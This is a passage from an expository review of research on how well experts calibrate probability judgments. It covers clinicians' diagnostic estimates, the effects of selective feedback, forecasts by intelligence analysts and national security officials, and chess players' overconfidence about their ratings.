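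Bolger names four conditions for good probability judgment: repeated events of the same type, unambiguous outcomes, usable feedback and experience with probabilities. Bolger thinks bridge meets all four. If so, amateurs meet them too, at least to some degree, so the conditions alone cannot explain why only the experts were calibrated. The last condition is the most doubtful, because players rarely state probabilities. But experts rarely state them either, which suggests that people can become calibrated by making decisions that depend on probabilities, without years of stating them.

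The experts had presumably played many more deals than the amateurs and understood them better, and either difference could explain their calibration. Selection could also explain it, because Keren compared people who were already experts with people who were not. Someone who judges odds well from the start will win more often and may be more likely to keep playing until they become an expert. A study that followed beginners for several years and asked them for probabilities throughout would show whether their calibration improved with practice or whether the badly calibrated players gave up.

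## Clinicians

Clinicians are the usual example of experts whose probabilities are poorly calibrated. Bridge players see the result of every contract, but a doctor who sends a patient home to rest may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia. Most doctors also get little practice at stating probabilities because, as Keren observed, it is rarely part of their job. But researchers have tested only some kinds of medical judgment, and clinicians were well calibrated on a few of them.

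### Pneumonia in an outpatient clinic

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published in 1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, reported that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance of pneumonia in the patients they were treating. When the physicians put the chance at 90%, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia, according to Dawson (1995) in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, a review of research on physicians' judgment.

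Yet the physicians knew a good deal about pneumonia. They gave more weight to symptoms whose presence or absence was more informative and appeared to use the base rate correctly. In terms of Keren's two processes, they seemed to have a reasonable model of the illness but to translate it into probabilities that were much too high.

In a 1983 paper that Dawson cites, the same two researchers showed a possible flaw in the model, which was that physicians diagnosing pneumonia used abnormal findings but not normal ones. A fever makes pneumonia more likely and clear-sounding lungs make it less likely, so a doctor who counts the fever but overlooks the lungs will overestimate the probability. This finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier one that physicians allowed for absent symptoms, but it would help explain why they erred in one direction.

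Doctors made a similar error with sore throats. Dawson describes a study by Poses and colleagues in which experienced physicians gave adult patients an average probability of 62% of having a streptococcal infection, when only 8% had one. Their estimates also discriminated only modestly between patients with and without the infection. A randomly chosen infected patient would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a study of outpatient pneumonia by Dawson and Speroff, the figure was 73%, and calibration was again poor.

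Clinicians can apparently know how common a disease is and still overestimate the chance that a particular patient has it, so ignorance of the base rate doesn't explain the overestimates well. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues (1982) found that experienced clinicians and physician assistants accurately judged how common three cough-related diagnoses were among outpatients.

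Clinicians may overestimate the probability of a serious illness because they fear missing it. Dawson uses the term value-induced bias for cases where the harm a disease could do affects the estimate of how likely it is, and cites two studies that found this bias in medical settings. Weather forecasters who overstate the chance of dangerous weather may be making the same mistake.

Inflated probability estimates don't always lead to bad decisions, which may be one reason they persist. In their second study, Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. The cutoffs differed widely between physicians. A doctor who estimates 60% when the true chance is 10%, but treats only patients with estimates above 60%, may treat the same people as a calibrated colleague with a cutoff of 10%,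 in which case nothing in the doctor's practice would reveal the error.

### Selective feedback

Doctors usually learn whether a patient had pneumonia only if they order an X-ray, and they order one only if they already suspect pneumonia. Their feedback is therefore selective, unlike a weather forecaster's.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with a cough, 30 of whom have pneumonia. She X-rays the 100 who worry her most and finds pneumonia in 20 of them. The other 10 patients with pneumonia recover at home or go to another doctor, and she never learns that they had it.

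| | Patients | With pneumonia | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rayed | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not X-rayed | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| All patients with a cough | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The doctor sees a rate of 20%, which is correct for the patients she X-rays, but the true rate among everyone with a cough is 3%. She overestimates only if she applies the 20% to everyone with a cough. If she instead assumed that everyone she did not X-ray was healthy, she would count 20 cases in 1,000 patients and arrive at 2%, which is too low. Selective feedback can therefore cause overestimation or underestimation, depending on what the doctor assumes about the patients she did not test.

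The 3% in this example is realistic. *When should a chest x-ray be used to evaluate acute-onset productive cough* includes figures from a 1984 study by Diehr and colleagues, in which 46 of 1,758 patients, or 2.6%, had pneumonia.

Selective feedback can also mislead the doctor about symptoms. Suppose she X-rays only patients with a fever. Every pneumonia patient she finds will then have a fever, and she may conclude that pneumonia always causes one. The 10 patients she missed had no fever, but she never learns that they were ill. She will keep using fever to decide whom to X-ray, and each new case will seem to confirm the rule.

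In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, the companion to the pneumonia study, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not request them for every patient who had it. The physicians favoured the signs that seemed to go with pneumonia among the patients they had chosen to X-ray, and these predicted it less accurately than the signs that went with it among all the cases. The "illusion of validity" is people's unjustified trust in a judgment when the evidence they happen to see agrees with it.

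Reading medical research may not correct the problem. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to examine a similar loop in research, where studies of diagnosed patients shape the accepted picture of a disease, which then affects who gets diagnosed. If doctors rarely diagnose a disease in people without a fever, studies of diagnosed patients will include few such people.

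The clinic study is good evidence that selective feedback affects which symptoms doctors rely on, but weaker evidence that it caused the inflated probabilities, especially since clinicians seem to know how common the diagnoses are. Researchers could test this directly by X-raying some patients at random, telling one group of doctors the results, and checking whether that group's estimates improved more than other doctors' did. But X-rays cost money and expose people to radiation, and in the example above the doctor would have to X-ray 900 more patients to find the 10 missing cases. Dawson notes that cost, ethics and practicality often prevent doctors from ordering the test that would settle a diagnosis.

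### Predictions that change their own outcome

Treatment causes a second distortion because it can change the outcome the doctor predicted. Suppose a doctor thinks each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of dying and gives all of them a drug that halves the risk. If about 20 die, the doctor seems to have overestimated the risk by 20 percentage points, even though 40% may have been right for untreated patients.

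The distortion can also hide a mistake. If a doctor judges that a patient has almost no chance of survival, the medical team may withdraw life support. The patient's death will then appear to confirm the prediction, even if further treatment would have saved the patient.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking doctors for the patient's chance of death under the planned treatment. But a doctor learning from experience still never sees how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment.

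Treatment can make it harder to learn whether a diagnosis was right, even though it cannot change whether the patient had the disease when examined. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners about an invented patient with a fever and a cough. Nearly all would give antibiotics if the X-ray was positive for pneumonia, and 72.5% would do so even if it was negative. When a patient recovers after taking antibiotics, the infection appears to have been bacterial, but many patients with viral infections would have recovered without them.

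Doctors can also affect an outcome by doing their own work well, and those who run clinical trials are too hopeful about it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares trial leaders' forecasts with what happened:

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trial achieved its main scientific result | 59.6% | 43.3% |
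| The trial recruited enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| The trial closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The leaders' Brier score for the main result was 0.25, the score anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Their scores for recruitment and closing on time were worse. The leaders had a stake in these projects, as the bridge players did when predicting their own scores, so the forecasts are weak evidence of how well the same people would judge a patient's illness.

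### X-rays and throat cultures

A comparison within one profession avoids some of the problems of comparing doctors with forecasters. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) asked 56 pediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the probability that a chest X-ray or throat culture would be positive. Of the 392 X-rays, 28.6% were positive, as were 32.9% of the 595 throat cultures.

For X-rays, pediatricians with more training had better calibration and better discrimination. For throat cultures, neither improved regularly with training.

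A difference in base rates cannot explain this, because the two rates were similar. A simple lack of feedback cannot explain it either, because the doctor can look up the result of either test. Symptoms may be less informative about a throat infection than about pneumonia, but that would mainly limit discrimination, since a doctor could stay calibrated by giving the base rate as the estimate for every patient.

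The timing of the result may matter more. A doctor can often look at an X-ray while the child is still in the building and compare it with the child's symptoms and chest sounds. A throat culture takes a day or more to grow, and by then the doctor has seen many other children and may not remember how likely the infection had seemed. Trainees may also discuss X-rays with senior colleagues more often than they discuss cultures. Berwick and Thibodeau's results fit both explanations, but their study tested neither.

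The study also compared pediatricians with different levels of experience instead of following the same ones as they trained, so the more experienced doctors may have differed from the trainees in other ways or seen different kinds of patients. Each pediatrician judged an average of only about seven X-rays and eleven cultures, far too few to measure one person's calibration.

Selective feedback was less of a problem here than in the pneumonia clinic, because the pediatricians predicted results only for children who had the test, and their past experience came from the same kind of patient. The doctor in the worked example would also do well on this task, since 20% is the right figure for the patients she X-rays. Good calibration on tested patients therefore does not show that a doctor is calibrated on all the patients she sees.

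### Estimates for invented patients

Many of the most striking figures about clinicians come from surveys about hypothetical patients. Morgan and colleagues gave practitioners four short cases and asked for the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research. The table shows the practitioners' median estimates, with the panel's range in brackets.

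| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart (exercise test) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection (urine culture) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

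These figures compare respondents' estimates for hypothetical patients with published rates. Hypothetical patients have no outcomes to check the estimates against, so the figures can't be used to plot a calibration curve. Many respondents were trainees or worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker than average, and their estimates may have been more accurate for the patients they usually treat.

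The practitioners gave estimates before and after each test, so errors in their starting estimates can be separated from errors in updating. A test result multiplies the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) by the likelihood ratio. The panel put this ratio between 13 and 33 for a positive mammogram. Someone who started at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and updated correctly would reach a probability between 41% and 63%. The practitioners' median after a positive mammogram was 50%, which is inside that range, so most of their error came from their starting estimates.

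The practitioners greatly overrated the exercise test. Using the panel's likelihood ratio of about 2 to 2.7, a positive result should have raised a 10% probability to about 18–23%, but the practitioners' median was 70%.

The median estimated probability of breast cancer was 5% both before the mammogram and after a negative one. This resembles the pneumonia clinic, where physicians neglected normal findings.

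Small probabilities make it hard to say how bad an error is. A doctor who gave a 5% chance of breast cancer to every woman like the one in the case would be wrong by less than 5 percentage points, and would have a better calibration index than the judge in the first worked example. But the estimate would be about twenty times too high, and the error in percentage points would grow when a positive mammogram multiplied the odds. The same problem arises in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, where 414 physicians in Istanbul gave a median of 5% for cervical cancer before any test, when the evidence suggested 0.01%. Some of them may not have thought of answering with a fraction of a percent.

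Experience made little difference in Morgan and colleagues' survey. Fully trained physicians' median estimates of the probability of disease before testing were somewhat closer to the evidence than trainees' for breast cancer (2% against 5%) and heart disease (5% against 10%), but slightly further from it for pneumonia (85% against 80%).

One question, which required only arithmetic, asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The test detects every case but also gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one will have a true positive result and about 50 will have false ones, so the correct answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Many practitioners may not think in probabilities at all, and one told the researchers that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine".

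Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis may also adjust too little to the difficulty of the case. In a 2013 study featured in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, Meyer and colleagues gave physicians two easy cases and two hard ones. According to Bottom Line Inc, the 118 physicians diagnosed 55% of the easy cases correctly and 5.8% of the hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from just over 7 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings were not probabilities, but the pattern is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect.

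### Attempts to correct the estimates

Showing doctors the actual frequencies can bring their estimates down quickly. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, researchers interviewed 25 physicians about a rare lung infection in intensive care patients with weak immune systems. The physicians typically overestimated how common the infection was by 16 percentage points, and the chance of infection after two laboratory tests by 22 and 27 points. After they saw the researchers' data on real patients, the first error fell to 2 points and the other two became underestimates of 3 points.

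Five of the 25 physicians were experts on the infection, and they had overestimated it too. The presentation helped both groups, though they may just have been repeating figures from it. The interviews do not show whether the physicians' estimates for their next patients improved.

Learning the right answer case by case was less effective. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which some trainee doctors saw the correct diagnosis for each case and others did not. On difficult cases, the feedback did not bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, and it made them more underconfident about cases they had diagnosed correctly. An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same feedback helped on easier cases. Case-by-case feedback may be less effective partly because, as with the amateur bridge players, single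 results show no pattern until someone groups them by confidence.

### Clinicians who are well calibrated

In studies of outpatient pneumonia, sore throats and hypothetical patients, clinicians generally overestimated the chance that a patient had the disease they were considering. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) states that clinicians generally do this, but the pattern does not hold for every disease or setting.

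Emergency physicians have judged the probability of a heart attack much better. Dawson describes a study by Tierney and colleagues in which physicians estimated this probability for emergency patients with chest pain. Their calibration was generally good, but they overestimated the risk when they gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. Their discrimination was also very good. When one patient was having a heart attack and another was not, the first got the higher estimate about 87% of the time.

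Intensive care doctors have also done well at predicting survival. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (Winkler and Poses, 1993) compared four types of physician and found all four reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced and expert physicians performed best overall, mainly because they were better at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would not.

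Some specialists tend to be underconfident. In *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision*, physicians' probability estimates were on average too high below 60% and too low above it.

Feedback is a plausible reason for the intensive care results. Staff learn whether each patient left the unit alive, whatever the doctor predicted, and the outcome is unambiguous. Emergency doctors may not hear what happened to a patient they sent home, yet they were also fairly well calibrated.

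Other studies of intensive care complicate this explanation. Dawson reports that physicians predicting deaths in hospital had consistently good discrimination but variable calibration, even though they should all have received similar feedback. Treatment decisions could account for some of the variation, since a hospital that withdraws life support sooner will make its doctors' predictions of death look more accurate. Physicians predicting whether seriously ill patients would survive for two and six months tended to overestimate the number of deaths. They would have had less feedback on those predictions, because many of the patients had left the hospital by then.

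## Intelligence analysts and national security officials

Like clinicians, intelligence analysts have a reputation for poor calibration and face some of the same obstacles. If a government heeds a warning, it may prevent the event, much as treatment can change a patient's outcome. Analysts also word many forecasts too loosely for anyone to say afterwards whether they came true. But the two largest studies had different results. Military officers and civilian officials surveyed in one were severely overconfident, while the forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports examined in the other were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious.

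### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 national security officials at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty countries, all NATO allies or partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving in the armed forces. The civilians worked in foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government, so the survey covers a much wider group than intelligence analysts.

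Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each one was true, and together the officials made 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Of the statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true, 57% were true, as were 32% of those they gave a 10% chance. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, slightly more often than Keren's amateur bridge players.

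The officials knew something about these subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that 68% of them had a Brier score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their average score was 0.280.

Friedman compared the officials with 775 members of the public, who took the same survey that one class at the US National War College had taken. The public were about as overconfident as the officials. When either group gave a statement an 80% chance of being true, it was true 55% of the time. A career in national security had apparently done little to improve the officials' calibration on questions about their own field.

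Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Unfamiliarity with numbers therefore does not explain the officials' overconfidence. They were even more overconfident about forecasts than about current facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

### Two experiments within the survey

Friedman also tested whether a brief warning would help. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. They also saw the earlier group's calibration curve. This material took an average of two minutes to read. Another 643 officials took the survey without the warning.

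The officials who read the warning had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but large for two minutes' reading. The officials who read the warning also gave less extreme answers, which were an average of 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this extra caution.

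Even with the warning, the average official did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted. Like the art students who saw their own calibration graphs, the officials may have learned only to give less extreme answers, which helps only people who are already overconfident. A longer course also seems to help. Friedman cites a study by Megan Kelly and David Mandel in which six instructional videos improved the accuracy of intelligence analysts' judgments.

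The other experiment was about false positives, meaning false statements that people believe. The officials' error was 33 points when they said 90% but only 22 points when they said 10%, so they seemed too ready to accept what they read. But the choice of statements could also have produced this pattern, for instance if more were false than true.

To rule that out, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions. Some officials estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to no more than 100%. The total averaged 110% across 280 such pairs and exceeded 100% in 244 of them. Estimates were therefore about five percentage points too high on average, whichever statement was true. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement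 might be true than why it might be false, or that they tend to agree with the statement they are given.

### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made as part of their normal work. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011. One analyst, for example, thought it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and recorded this as a probability of 10%. The analyst's manager reviewed each forecast, and other experts and officials usually commented on the draft.

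The forecasts had a calibration index of 0.016, or a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events occurred. Analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. The forecasts also discriminated very well, accounting for 76% of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones.

Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were on average 7.6 points less extreme than they should have been given the outcomes. The median shortfall was 10.6 points for forecasts that experts rated as harder and 4.4 for easier ones, which is the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. The shortfall was also larger for forecasts that mattered more to policy.

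Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme would have corrected most of the error. Changing 75% to 90%, 90% to 100% and so on reduced the typical gap from 13 points to 5. They derived and tested these changes on the same forecasts, so the method might help less with new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without checking their own records. Friedman instead advises officials to make forecasts less extreme, treating a likely event as closer to 60% than to 90%. That would have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

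Later studies of Canadian intelligence found the same pattern. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. These were very well calibrated but underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reanalysed its data. They found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts gave numerical probabilities.

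Mandel and Irwin also found that the forecasts became much less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of words such as "likely". In the 2014 study, the numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Government readers saw the words instead, so the probabilities they inferred may have been worse calibrated than the ones the analysts had in mind.

### American reports

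Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found much worse calibration in a smaller study of 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The calibration index was 0.097, which corresponds to a typical gap of 31 percentage points between the estimated probabilities and how often the events happened. For example, only eight of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate as around 70% likely happened. Chance raises the index when there are so few forecasts, but here it would add only about 0.01.

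Stastny and Lehner compared the reports with a prediction market in which US intelligence staff bet points on the same events. The market's prices, read as probabilities, had a calibration index of 0.047, which is better than the reports' index but much worse than the Canadian forecasts'.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the study had largely measured the five readers' own judgment. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and their estimates of the report's forecast tended to agree with them (a correlation of 0.52). The reports also looked more accurate when the readers were good forecasters themselves. The reports left much room for interpretation. In Stastny and Lehner's data, readers' estimates differed by 50 points or more for 22 of the 83 forecasts with at least two readers.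 The poor score therefore reflects vague writing and the readers' opinions as well as the original analysts' judgment.

The method does not always produce poor results, however. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), a study from the research organisation MITRE, applied it to ten documents. Two were declassified summaries of US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments for senior policymakers, and the rest came from commercial publishers. The experts who decided whether each event had happened did not see the original forecasts.

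The documents' 144 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated and slightly overconfident. For example, readers interpreted the documents as giving 34 events an 80% chance, and 28 of them (82%) happened. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to be under an illusion about their own accuracy, but acknowledged that the results did not support this. They also saw no sign that forecasts had become wrong because governments acted on them, although ten documents are too few to rule this out.

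US intelligence forecasts may also have improved over time. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments in National Intelligence Estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but later ones were better.

### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study of political experts is the usual evidence that knowledge of world affairs does not produce good forecasts. Stastny and Lehner collected calibration indices from several studies, including Tetlock's, which makes a rough comparison possible:

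| Forecasts | Calibration index | Typical gap | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian reports (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) | 0.016 | 13 points | Underconfidence |
| US and commercial documents (Lehner and colleagues) | 0.018 | 13 points | Slight overconfidence |
| Tetlock's political experts | 0.025 | 16 points | Overconfidence |
| US prediction market (Stastny and Lehner) | 0.047 | 22 points | Probabilities too high |
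| US reports (Stastny and Lehner) | 0.097 | 31 points | Probabilities too high |

On this index, Tetlock's experts were only a little worse than the Canadian analysts, but the two groups differed far more in discrimination, the ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not. According to Mandel and Barnes, even the best of Tetlock's forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadians. The contrast between calibrated analysts and uncalibrated pundits is therefore partly a difference in discrimination.

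Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, explain that the experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more. By comparison, 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. The experts also did worse when they held strong theories and did not feel accountable for their answers. Like the Israeli students who judged Nixon's visits, they misremembered their forecasts. Lehner and colleagues report Tetlock's finding that the experts' recollections shifted by about 10 to 15 points towards what had happened.

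### Quick answers and reviewed reports

The difference between the survey and the Canadian reports probably comes partly from how much time and effort went into each answer. In Friedman's study, giving a class the survey, processing the answers and returning the results took about twenty minutes, so the officials spent at most about 40 seconds on each question. They were also told not to look anything up. The Canadian analysts could do research and consult colleagues before settling on a probability.

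Friedman says the survey measures intuition, not the quality of real decisions. Intuition still matters, because officials often have to decide quickly and their first impressions can influence their later analysis. But the survey cannot show how much of the overconfidence would remain after research and discussion. Discussion sometimes corrects the errors of a group's members and sometimes makes them worse, especially when the members already agree.

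### Who chooses the questions

The Canadian analysts chose which forecasts to make within the topics they covered, so they could leave out events that seemed unpredictable. The officials had to answer survey questions set by researchers. As Mandel wrote in the magazine Policy Options, it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The Canadian analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, so they would have been overconfident overall only if their average confidence had exceeded 94%.

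Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the Canadian questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analyst assigned a probability of 0% or 10% to an event that did not happen, or 90% or 100% to one that did. They noted that the best teams in their own forecasting tournament achieved similar scores over similar periods.

In their original paper, Mandel and Barnes argued against the idea that easy questions had caused the underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder forecasts. But the experts rated difficulty after the events, when hindsight can make a surprising outcome seem predictable. Tetlock and Mellers also questioned what "harder" meant, since even the hardest questions in the Canadian reports might be easy compared with Tetlock's.

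In the follow-up, Mandel and Barnes tested this explanation in two other ways. The forecasts that analysts highlighted as a report's key judgments were as good as the rest. Forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, which ought to be the easiest, discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated, so near-certain predictions cannot account for all of the analysts' skill. But both tests compare forecasts that analysts chose to make, so they cannot show how the analysts would do on questions chosen by someone else.

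The mix of outcomes does not show how difficult the questions were either. The 2014 figures imply that about 40% or about 60% of the predicted events happened, so always stating the base rate would have produced a poor Brier score of 0.24. But analysts could word a forecast either way, for example that a president would or would not win an election. Even very predictable events can therefore have a base rate near 50% if analysts phrase about half of them as things that will not happen.

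### Accountability and review

Mandel and Barnes think accountability is a likely reason for the analysts' caution. An analyst had to defend each forecast to a manager and then to sceptical readers in government, and mistakes on important questions could have serious consequences. By contrast, Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would keep their answers anonymous. The officials in Friedman's survey received their own results but did not have to justify their answers to anyone.

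Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The Canadian analysts were most cautious on important and difficult questions, where they had the most to fear from a confident mistake. Mandel and Barnes also cite an experiment in which accountability reduced people's overconfidence about others' personality traits. The analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply avoiding commitment by staying near 50%.

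Still, more caution improves calibration only when people would otherwise be overconfident. If the analysts' private judgments were already well calibrated, accountability may have made them underconfident without adding to their skill. It is unclear from the study whether this happened, because every analyst was accountable and nobody recorded their probabilities before the manager's review.

The American reports raise doubts about review in particular. Stastny and Lehner describe them as high-quality work that reflected the consensus of analysts from several agencies, yet the reports scored worst of all. Vague wording may have hidden better judgments, but review had evidently not removed the vagueness.

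Analytic standards may also improve forecasts without improving the probabilities attached to them. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide studied assessments from analyst training in the Dutch armed forces (*Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, 2025). More rigorous assessments tended to contain more successful predictions, but rigour was less strongly related to the precision of the probabilities.

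### Forecasts without clear outcomes

Mandel and Barnes's main results leave out many forecasts. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but 372 (16%) used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert into a number. Of the remaining 1,943, 381 (about 20%) had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. A few more were left out for other reasons, such as missing data.

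These exclusions would be misleading if analysts wrote most vaguely when they were least sure. Mandel and Barnes therefore recalculated the Brier score, which was 0.074 in the main analysis. It rose to 0.090 when they gave unclear outcomes partial values, such as 0.75 for an event that had partly occurred, and to 0.097 when they instead counted forecasts without numbers as 50%.

Under the harsher assumption that all 753 of these forecasts scored 0.25, the same as a coin toss, the overall score would be about 0.13, still far better than the officials' 0.28. So the exclusions alone probably don't explain the difference between the two studies. They leave more doubt about calibration, because a Brier score also depends on discrimination, and confident but mistaken forecasts could score worse than 0.25.

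The problem was larger in the 2017 follow-up, where 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44%) could not be scored. Analysts often did not make a reasonably definite claim, and the follow-up's favourable result applies only to cases where they did.

### Calibration without regular scorekeeping

The Canadian analysts may be a counterexample to the view that people need feedback to become calibrated. Mandel and Barnes describe them as working without systematic feedback on the quality of their forecasts, and most intelligence agencies keep no records of forecast quality. However, Mandel explains in Policy Options that Barnes, who ran the division, was already tracking how its forecasts turned out when the two met. It is unclear how much this tracking influenced the analysts.

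The analysts' early forecasts were about as well calibrated as the full set, which suggests that feedback did not gradually improve their calibration. Mandel (2009), in *Canadian Perspectives*, reported a calibration index of 0.014 for 580 forecasts from the first twenty months, compared with 0.016 for the whole period. Junior and senior analysts were equally well calibrated in this early set, so Mandel thought experience was unlikely to explain their good calibration. The analysts may have become well calibrated before they joined, since many had postgraduate degrees or had worked in the regions they covered.

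Another possible cause is the division's way of expressing uncertainty. Analysts had to choose a number and then use the matching phrase, so "almost certain" always meant 90%. This gave them regular practice with probabilities, even though Canadian analysts were reluctant to communicate uncertainty in numbers (Barnes, cited in Dhami, 2018, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*). But Mandel and Irwin found similar accuracy in forecasts without numbers, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation.

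Feedback does not guarantee good calibration. Participants in the prediction market learned exactly how accurate their forecasts had been, as Mandel points out, yet the market's calibration index was about three times that of the Canadian reports, which means it was less well calibrated. The market's questions were different and possibly harder, and a market price combines many people's bets, so this is only weak evidence about how feedback affects an individual's calibration.

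The Canadian analysts also got outcome feedback, although they did not see calibration scores. Someone who follows a country for a living will usually find out whether its president lost an election or its army crossed a border, whatever the forecast was, so this feedback is less selective than a doctor's. It works poorly for vague forecasts because, as Lehner and colleagues suspect, an analyst who wrote that something "may occur" can remember having meant "probably" if it happens and "probably not" if it doesn't. For definite forecasts, the analysts were in much the same position as the expert bridge players, who also learned the outcomes but not their scores. The analysts' record is therefore evidence that people can be well calibrated without seeing their scores, but not evidence that they can be well calibrated without learning what happened.

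## Chess players, poker players and finance chiefs

The Canadian analysts were well calibrated even though they did not see their scores. Tournament chess players constantly see theirs, as a public rating that rises or falls with their results, yet most think they are better than it shows. They are misjudging their own ability, which does not count as poor calibration here because the term covers only judgments about events. Finance executives are poorly calibrated in this sense, because they are overconfident about the return on the stock market, even though anyone can look up the result.

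### Chess players and their ratings

Chess organisations use the Elo system, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player should on average take this share of the points:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players should each score 50%, and a player rated 100 points higher than their opponent should score 64%. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) also gives the 64% figure. The winner of each game takes rating points from the loser, so players' ratings rise when they do better than their ratings predict.

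Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players gave their official rating and then the rating they thought would reflect their true ability. On average, they knew their official rating but estimated their true ability at 89 points higher. According to Young (2025), 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, which leaves well over half who thought it was too low.

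A player who claims 89 extra rating points in effect expects to score 62.5% against an equally rated opponent but will actually score about 50%. The researchers also asked about imaginary ten-game matches, and the answers were similar. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against an equal, and weaker players expected to win even more. The top-rated players judged themselves accurately.

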